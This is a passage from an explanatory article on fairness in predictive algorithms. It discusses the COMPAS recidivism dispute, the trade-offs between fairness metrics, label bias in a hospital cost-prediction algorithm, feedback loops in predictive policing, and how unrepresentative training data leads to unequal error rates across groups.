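| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the two error rates, both of which disfavoured Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge "unequivocally" in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later brand name, equivant. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly met.

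Both sets of figures come from the same eight counts, and both are correct. ProPublica's false positive rate is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend is rated high risk. A judge who sees a high-risk rating can use Northpointe's predictive value to estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Because the two groups had base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the two measures could not both be equal across the groups.

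The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap was unavoidable. Suppose COMPAS had caught 52 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, as it did for white defendants, and its higher-risk ratings had been right 59 per cent of the time in both. The false positive rates would still have been 38 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. Most, but not all, of the gap therefore follows from the difference in base rates once predictive values are equal. Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap while keeping predictive values equal would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent in the data.

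Even when only high scores are counted as positive, as some critics said ProPublica should have done, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high risk by COMPAS. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

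The exact percentages are uncertain because the data contain errors, though the identity holds for any table of counts. ProPublica found that about 4 per cent of a sample of its matches were wrong, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica had built the two-year datasets. The percentages also depend on arrests, which may not measure crime equally well for both groups.

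Northpointe's defence, that the same score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants, did not hold for women and men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, and men with the same score more than 60 per cent of the time, so a judge who read the score the same way for both would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

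How much the racial gap matters in practice depends on how courts use the rating. Chouldechova shows that under a simple policy where a higher-risk rating adds time to a sentence, the sentences of Black and white people who do not reoffend differ on average by the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added a year, the Broward figures would give a difference of about two and a half months. If the rating instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the gap would benefit Black people who do not reoffend.

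### Error rates and the spread of risk

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) disagree with the assumption, shared by ProPublica and Northpointe, that some measure from the confusion matrix should be equal across groups. They instead weigh the consequences of each decision. If detaining someone has a social cost c and preventing a crime has a benefit b, a judge should detain a defendant with risk r if r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b. If b is four times c, the threshold is 25 per cent for everyone.

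Using the same threshold for every group will usually produce unequal error rates, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 25 per cent. The judge will detain many people who would not have reoffended if a group has many members just above the threshold, but will detain few people from a group whose members are nearly all close to zero risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Fairness concerns how the judge treats people at the threshold, while error rates average over everyone on either side of it.

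Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward data, where police rearrested 21 per cent of Black and 12 per cent of white defendants for a violent offence. To equalise false positive rates with the least overall harm, a judge would have to replace the single detention threshold of 25 per cent with thresholds of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its argument makes sense only in this order.) The judge would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify detention, and release some Black defendants whose risk was above the original threshold. If most victims of violence live in the same community as the offender, the harm from those releases would fall mainly on Black residents.

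This also weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalised odds rewards decision-makers for collecting better data on groups they predict badly. The Broward predictions were about equally informative for both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the false positive rates were far apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by pooling high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the white rate when their AUC reached 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, which Black defendants were detained depended largely on chance.

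A group's false positive rate can improve because the group is treated worse. Suppose police in Broward had arrested another 500 Black residents for minor drug offences, and COMPAS had correctly rated them all as low risk. The number of false positives would still be 805, but the number of Black defendants who did not reoffend would rise from 1,795 to 2,295, so the rate would drop from 45 to 35 per cent.

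The case for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that errors harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss how both assumptions can fail. Detention might do more damage in Black communities, for example, which could justify different thresholds. Scores based only on postcode are calibrated if Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, so a bank could use calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy Black applicants because their neighbours defaulted, much as American banks once did through the illegal practice of redlining.

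### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven group metrics that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness and looks for a plainly fair prediction that still fails them. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50 per cent. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better.

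Room A happens to contain 12 people with 75 per cent coins and 8 with 12.5 per cent coins. Room B contains 10 people with 60 per cent coins and 10 with 40 per cent coins. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
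| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's coin example, ten of the eleven metrics fail, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal and nobody has done anything unfair. Only calibration within groups is satisfied. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50 per cent, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is a necessary condition of fairness. That would make the impossibility theorems much less troubling, because a conflict between metrics that fairness does not require is not a moral dilemma.

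Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates can still be evidence that something is wrong, such as a hidden use of group membership, and that calibration may not be enough for fairness. He also accepts that race, unlike a room, affects how people behave and what their records contain. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, he would often rather change the decision based on it, or the social conditions behind it, than the prediction.

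*People are not coins*, a reply by Corinna Hertweck and three other researchers (2023), argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, while a defendant's risk score describes how other people with similar records behaved. A defendant can reasonably object to being judged by how those people behaved, particularly if the police treated them differently because of their race.

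Hedden's example refutes the view that unequal error rates always amount to unfairness. It leaves open whether the gaps in a real system are fair, because nobody can determine a person's true risk from a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also separates comparative complaints from non-comparative ones, which have nothing to do with equality between groups. For example, a court that detains someone on a careless prediction wrongs that person even if it is equally careless with everyone else.

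### How close the metrics can come

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues found that if an organisation accepts gaps of a few percentage points, many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value become possible, even when base rates differ moderately. They also found models that achieved such combinations on five real datasets. Chouldechova had already noticed that letting predictive values differ by 5 percentage points in the COMPAS data allowed a large range of error rates. Someone who knows the base rates and has chosen a tolerance can check whether a solution is arithmetically possible before training a model.

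This is compatible with a second theorem, in which Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The more deviation from the conditions is allowed, the further base rates can be from equal, or prediction from perfect.

The experiments by Bell and colleagues also suggest that the metrics are easier to reconcile when an organisation can select only a few people, such as the candidates for a handful of interviews. Part of the reason is that gaps are measured by subtraction. When TPR and PPV are equal across groups, Chouldechova's identity fixes the ratio of the false positive rates, however many people the system flags. In the benefits example, this ratio is always 2.7. If the office catches 80 per cent of overpaid claimants, the false positive rates are 20 and 7.5 per cent,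 a gap of 12.5 points. If it has few investigators and catches only 20 per cent, the rates are 5 and 1.9 per cent, a gap of about 3 points. Under a tolerance of 5 points, the second system would pass and the first would fail, but in both a correctly paid member of A is 2.7 times as likely to be investigated. Approximate fairness is therefore a greater achievement if the concern is the absolute number of mistakes than if it is relative risk.

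Other researchers change different assumptions. Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates if calibration applies to the scores and the error rates to the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), which reviews several such attempts, including this one, drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the rule. If people respond to the rule, its designer can influence their behaviour as well as classify it, and the paper constructs rules that achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. This proves that such rules exist in a model, but a court or bank would need to know a great deal about people's incentives to find one.

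*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, so adding more metrics to an audit does not solve the problem either. The paper also finds that approximate fairness remains possible, with some loss of predictive power.

There is little evidence on how often the metrics disagree in real systems. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, April 2026) tested two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on whether pairs of photographs from a public dataset showed the same person. It compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates across four groups, and combined the differences into a "Fairness Disagreement Index". Half of the index measures how far apart two metrics place the same group after rescaling, and half measures how differently they rank the groups. The index is zero when the metrics agree completely. As the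 threshold rose, it went from 1.14 to 1.10 for FaceNet and from 1.05 to 0.99 for ArcFace. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The dataset had no demographic information, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. In his printed results, all three metrics rank the groups identically, from A–F as the best served to S–Z as the worst. Applying his formula to those results gives 0.02 if accuracy is reversed so that a higher number means worse performance on every metric, and 0.91 if it is not. The published method does not mention reversing it. The printed results are also inconsistent. Alsayed reports 90 per cent accuracy for a group with a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 3 per cent, but those rates imply an accuracy between 95 and 97 per cent. His tests across thresholds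 are more informative. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates shrank and the gap in false negative rates grew, so an auditor could reach opposite verdicts on the same model by choosing a different metric.

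## Choosing the outcome to predict

A model learns from recorded outcomes, and most fairness metrics compare its predictions with the same records. If the records are less accurate for one group than for another, the error carries over into both the model and the metric. Because of this problem, which researchers call label bias, a system can pass its fairness tests and still disadvantage a group.

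### What equal error rates can hide

Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example took its counts from its own case files. On those counts the model meets equalised odds, but the same files could come from any of three situations:

| What is wrong with the files | True base rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
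| Half of B's overpayments are missing | 40% and 40% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Half of A's recorded overpayments are mistakes | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 35% and 20% |

In the second row, investigators have rarely looked at group B, so 200 of its overpaid members are recorded as correctly paid. The model flags these 200 at the same 20 per cent rate as everyone else recorded as correctly paid. An overpaid member of A is therefore much more likely to face an investigation than an overpaid member of B. In the third row, 200 members of A are recorded as overpaid when they were not. The model has learned to flag people like them, so a correctly paid member of A is almost twice as likely to face an investigation as a correctly paid member of B.

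An auditor with only the files would calculate equal error rates in all three cases. The demographic parity gap, which is calculated without the recorded outcome, is also the same in each case, so the auditor can't use it to determine which row is true.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known real case comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who would benefit most, and a positive result is good for the patient.

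In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and prediction target of one widely used commercial product. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

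The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The cause was the label, which was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor checking calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also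 discuss mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Because less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost made them look healthier than they were.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital couldn't get this result just by changing the label, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict. A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on three different labels, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each ranked highest:

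| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

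Doctors made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and selecting those with the worst predicted health in each score band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index of health and cost as the outcome to predict, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

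### Responses to the study

The paper did not name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified its maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial services and health departments then wrote to UnitedHealth, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. A competitor, Milliman, reported in 2020 that two of its models for Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, showed no racial bias by the definition Obermeyer and colleagues used. Because Milliman was testing its own products, independent confirmation would carry more weight.

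Researchers have since found similar problems with other medical labels. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early heart-risk score that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A later model added heart failure, the calculator that followed left it out, and a more recent set of equations includes it again. The paper also warns that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes could underestimate the risk for people who seldom see a doctor, a problem avoided by using a blood test instead.

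An accurate label can also be a questionable choice. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average. A model may therefore give them lower priority for screening because of disadvantages unrelated to lung cancer, and better measurement would not settle whether that is acceptable.

Sometimes the developer cannot replace the label because the decision itself is about spending. Medicare uses predicted spending to adjust payments to insurers, so if a group has received too little care in the past, accurate predictions will keep payments for its members low. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) sets fairer spending targets for several racial and ethnic groups and meets them by either constraining the payment formula or adjusting its results, with no loss of overall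 fit.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospitals that buy these products an equity checklist to use before purchase and sample contract clauses, as federal requirements narrow. Runquist notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients and that the evidence on other groups has gaps.

### When more information makes predictions worse

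Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding variables can make a model worse when the label is biased, although developers usually assume that extra variables can only help. Their main example is arrest, which tools such as COMPAS use as a stand-in for crime.

Suppose two people have each been arrested twice. Police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives, and one in ten where the second lives. Two arrests then suggest about 10 offences by the first person and 20 by the second. If neighbourhood has little effect of its own on offending, the first person is probably the lower risk. But a model trained to predict arrests will rate the first person as the higher risk, because people in that neighbourhood are arrested more. Without the neighbourhood variable, the model would rate the two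 equally, which is closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Y be the true outcome, L the label, Z the variable in question and X everything else in the model. The developer should leave out Z if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(L, Z | X) have opposite signs

This condition means that, among people who are otherwise alike, Z rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. They prove that leaving out Z then improves predictions of the true outcome, provided the full model is linear in Z. The condition is hard to check because the first covariance involves the true outcome, Y, which nobody has recorded. When they applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate who really reoffended, and the result depended on their assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas.

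The health data allow a firmer test because they include later illness as well as cost. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic traits. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients.

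This is consistent with the lending audit described earlier, in which adding race and gender corrected the scores. Default is a fairly direct record of what a lender wants to know, so more information about it helps. With a biased label, the same information can help the model reproduce the bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that fit this explanation. As the researchers added label bias to several datasets, unfairness grew fastest where other variables were strong proxies for group membership. In two datasets with only weak proxies, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference.

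*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) also changes the inputs and keeps the label. It describes people by criteria from a rubric, so the model works from features a person can read and question.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem, described earlier for refused loan applicants, also affects benefits offices, which learn about fraud only from the people they investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in the bail system, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed another crime if released.

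For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approve 800 from the first and 400 from the second. In both groups, 5 per cent of approved borrowers default. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rates among all applicants would be 4 per cent for the first group and 2 per cent for the second. If all of them would have defaulted, the rates would be 24 and 62 per cent. The true rates lie between these extremes, and the range is much wider for the second group because the lender refused more of its applicants.

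Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded traits would have repaid equally often. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers may have had such information, the data give only a range for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A single answer requires both the assumption and that similar people were sometimes approved and sometimes refused.

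Training only on accepted people can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In a constructed example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only people with one favourable trait, and all of them have good outcomes. Retraining on this group pushes the weight on the trait to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no cases that would count against a higher weight.

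### Feedback loops

An early error can grow when a model's decisions determine which outcomes enter the records and the developer retrains the model on those records. Predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is a clear example. Officers record the crimes they find in the areas they patrol, which makes those areas look more criminal, so the software sends more patrols there.

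*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol decisions with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which neighbourhood the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

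If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols in the urn model is random and on average equals the split in the initial records, so the model does not correct an uneven start. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second neighbourhood, although its correct share is 52 per cent. In a simplified version, patrols start evenly split, and each later round is divided in proportion to the crimes recorded in the round before. The second neighbourhood then gets 52 per cent of patrols after one round, 72 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after fifty, because its small advantage is multiplied each time.

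Ensign and colleagues built on a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial system, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. PredPol kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the rates of drug use estimated from health surveys. Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the two districts with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

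Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards records from heavily patrolled areas more often. If police go to one district on 90 per cent of days and to the other on 10 per cent, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find in the first and 10 per cent of those they find in the second. In simulations, patrols then settled close to the correct split. Filtering PredPol's inputs in the same way also brought its predictions close to the true ratio, though they were very noisy. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if officers find crime more easily in some places than in others.

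The group under scrutiny can change as feedback continues. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore, which responded differently to feedback. Racial bias grew over time in most scenarios. In the exceptions, police attention was shifting from one racial group to another, and the researchers suspect that bias would have grown again in a longer run. All these studies are simulations, so they show how a loop can develop but not how often one occurs in real police forces.

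### Checking the label

Developers can compare several labels before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on health insurance claims. Using 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, the method could identify which of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) was the least biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people if collecting it for everyone would cost too much.

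The most direct remedy for selective labels is to check some people at random. The benefits office could investigate 100 members of group B whom the model did not flag. It should find about 6 overpayments if its files are accurate, and about 29 if half of B's overpayments are missing from them. Similarly, police could break the policing loop by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas, and a lender could approve a few applicants it would normally refuse.

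With these checks, the lender will lose money on some of the loans, and most of the claimants will be investigated for nothing. An organisation can make fewer checks by choosing cases carefully. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with estimates of extreme losses, ranks cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to the cost of obtaining it.

Random checks fill in missing labels but do not fix bad ones. If a hospital collected the medical costs of randomly chosen patients, Black patients would still have lower costs than equally sick white patients. An investigator who wrongly records overpayments in group A will make the same mistake in a random sample, so a different person needs to review those cases.

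A court cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random, so Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested in 2017 that researchers use the differences between judges instead. If cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, the defendants released by a lenient judge show what might have happened to similar people whom a stricter judge detained. This method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

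Some outcomes can never be checked. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and nobody can then find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models trained on several equally defensible guesses about what would have happened to such patients. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for the others differed drastically. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates models separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. For the unknown outcomes, it compares predictions with experts' judgements of what would have happened. These judgements are imperfect, but using them is better than leaving these patients out of the test.

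## How unrepresentative training data causes unequal errors

Even when the labels are accurate, a model can make more mistakes about one group because its training data include too few members of that group or leave out the kinds of cases they present. Collecting more representative data is the usual advice and often helps, but some gaps in error rates remain, and extra data sometimes widen them.

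### What "representative" means

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers in 1979 and 1980 on the many things people meant by "representative sampling". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found that the ambiguity persists in machine learning. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2021. About 61 per cent described their data as covering a diverse range of cases, and 14 per cent as a miniature of some population. Another 9 per cent of the papers called their data representative without giving any reason. (A paper could fall into several categories.)

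A miniature contains each group in the same proportion as the population, which makes it the right sample for estimating a population average. A sample with good coverage includes every relevant kind of case, so it usually contains more rare cases than a miniature would. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also list a use of "representative" that matters less here, in which a few typical cases stand for a whole group.

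A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion, or can cover every group, and still contain too few examples of a small group for a model to learn from. Native Americans make up 0.9 per cent of the Californian census records that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used, so a miniature of 1,000 people would include about nine of them. A sample could meet a strict definition of coverage with only one. The ambiguity of "representative" also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act requires sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems.

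### Why a single rule favours the larger group

Most training algorithms look for the rule with the lowest average error. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from the fact that this average weights each group's error by the group's size. If 90 per cent of the examples come from group A and 10 per cent from group B,

average error = 0.9 × error in A + 0.1 × error in B

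Suppose a hospital offers a scan to patients whose blood test reading is above a cut-off, so a positive result benefits those who are ill. The best cut-off is 60 for group A and 40 for group B. At its best cut-off, each group has an error rate of 5 per cent. The error grows with the square of the distance from that point, so a cut-off that is 10 points off adds 5 percentage points and one that is 20 points off adds 20. The single cut-off with the lowest average error is then

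0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58

Other training mixes give other cut-offs. The last column shows the error rate among the hospital's actual patients, 90 per cent of whom belong to A:

| Training data, A and B | Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Error among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 58 | 5.2% | 21.2% | 6.8% |
| 75% and 25% | 55 | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.3% |
| 50% and 50% | 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
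| Any mix, with a cut-off for each group | 60 and 40 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With the 90/10 split, the error rate is four times as high for group B as for group A, mostly because the hospital misses illness in people with readings between 40 and 58. Collecting ten times as much data with the same split would leave the cut-off at 58. Balanced data make the error rates equal, but they nearly double group A's error rate and raise the total number of mistakes.

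Separate cut-offs are better for everyone, but a model can use them only if its data include group membership or other variables that reveal it. The data must also include enough members of B to locate B's cut-off accurately, so the size of the smaller group becomes the main constraint.

### How a group's error falls with more data

Rolf and colleagues describe a group's error with a formula that separates the effect of its own examples from the effect of everyone's:

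error in group g ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The constants σ and τ measure how much the group's error depends on n_g and n respectively, the exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as data is added, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. τ is zero if the groups have nothing in common that helps prediction, so that only a group's own examples help, and σ is zero if group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, so that examples from any group help equally.

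If σ and p are the same for two groups, the training set that gives the best overall accuracy under this formula has a larger share of the smaller group than the population does. With p equal to 1, the best training set for a 90/10 population is split 75/25. This is because an additional example reduces error more in a group that has few of them, which outweighs the group's small share of the average. In the hospital table, the same 75/25 mix lowered overall accuracy, because a model restricted to one cut-off can become more accurate for B only by becoming less accurate for A.

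Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, with different results:

- In photographs of animals and vehicles, where the model had to decide whether the subject travels by air or land, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own examples.
- In images of skin lesions, patients aged 55 or over gained little from images of younger patients, but younger patients did gain from images of older ones.
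- In book reviews, online course records and census data, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own share.

The exponents indicate how much more data an improvement would take. For the animal and vehicle photographs, p was about 0.5, so halving the part of the error that depends on a group's own examples takes about four times as many of them. For older patients in the skin data, p was 0.2, so the same reduction takes 32 times as many. These estimates are rough, and Rolf and colleagues warn against treating them as prescriptions. When they used small pilot samples of book reviews to plan a dataset eight times larger, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

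They also found that overall error barely changed across a wide range of training mixes, while error for individual groups changed considerably. A developer can therefore often improve results for a small group without reducing overall accuracy much, but will not notice this by tracking only overall error. Giving a small group's examples extra weight during training helped most when there were very few of them, but it helped less than a dataset with a better mix of groups would have.

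### Bias, variance and noise

More data cannot fix every kind of error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average error into three parts:

error in group g = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the variables available. Bias, in this technical sense, is the extra error from a model that is typically wrong where the best one would be right, often because it is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from the accident of which examples happened to be in the training set. (For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights noise and variance, because an unstable or badly fitted model is sometimes right by luck.) The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part:

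gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

In the hospital example, the single cut-off creates bias against B, and having few examples of B would create variance in a model with two cut-offs. The 5 per cent error that remains at the best cut-offs is noise. It is equal in both groups, so it does not add to the gap.

The remedy depends on whether the gap in error between groups comes mainly from bias, variance or noise. A more flexible model reduces bias and more examples reduce variance, but only new variables reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new variables or added bias or variance. Adding bias or variance means deliberately making worse predictions for some people.

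Variance is the easiest part to estimate, which a developer can do by retraining the model on different samples. The developer can also plot each group's error as the training set grows. If the gap between groups is still narrowing, more data should narrow it further.

Chen and colleagues measured how the size of the training set affected error gaps in a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. A false negative is someone who earns more than that but whom the model predicts does not. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between women's and men's false negative rates shrank by 40 per cent. Extrapolating to unlimited data, they estimated that gaps of 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

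Much of the gap came from executives and managers, among whom the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women and 16 per cent of the high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54 per cent of the women and 46 per cent of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed categories of managerial jobs might help more than data on additional people.

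A group's share of the training data does not always predict how accurate a model will be for that group. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71 per cent of the data, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 per cent. Black patients had a similar death rate to Hispanic patients but a much higher error rate.

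### Face analysis and face recognition

Concern about unrepresentative data grew after Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their paper, *Gender Shades*, grouped faces by gender and by skin type, using a dermatological scale. According to the summary in *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), the highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, the best-served group.

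Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two standard collections of face images and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. When a test set is this unbalanced, the overall error rate can be low even if the software often fails on an underrepresented group. If darker-skinned women made up 5 per cent of a test set and the software misclassified 34.7 per cent of them but only 0.8 per cent of everyone else, the overall error rate would be 2.5 per cent.

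*Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, found that the vendors named in the first audit had since updated their products and greatly reduced the gaps, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. Rolf and colleagues add that companies did this by collecting more data on the groups they had served badly, and that overall accuracy often rose too. This is good evidence that targeted data can help, though the companies may also have made other changes.

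Gender classifiers still make large errors in some tests. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that InsightFace correctly classified 85 per cent of women's faces generated to look happy, but only 28.5 per cent of those generated to look unhappy. For DeepFace, the rates were 69 and 11.3 per cent. All the faces came from an image generator, so these rates may not hold for photographs of real people.

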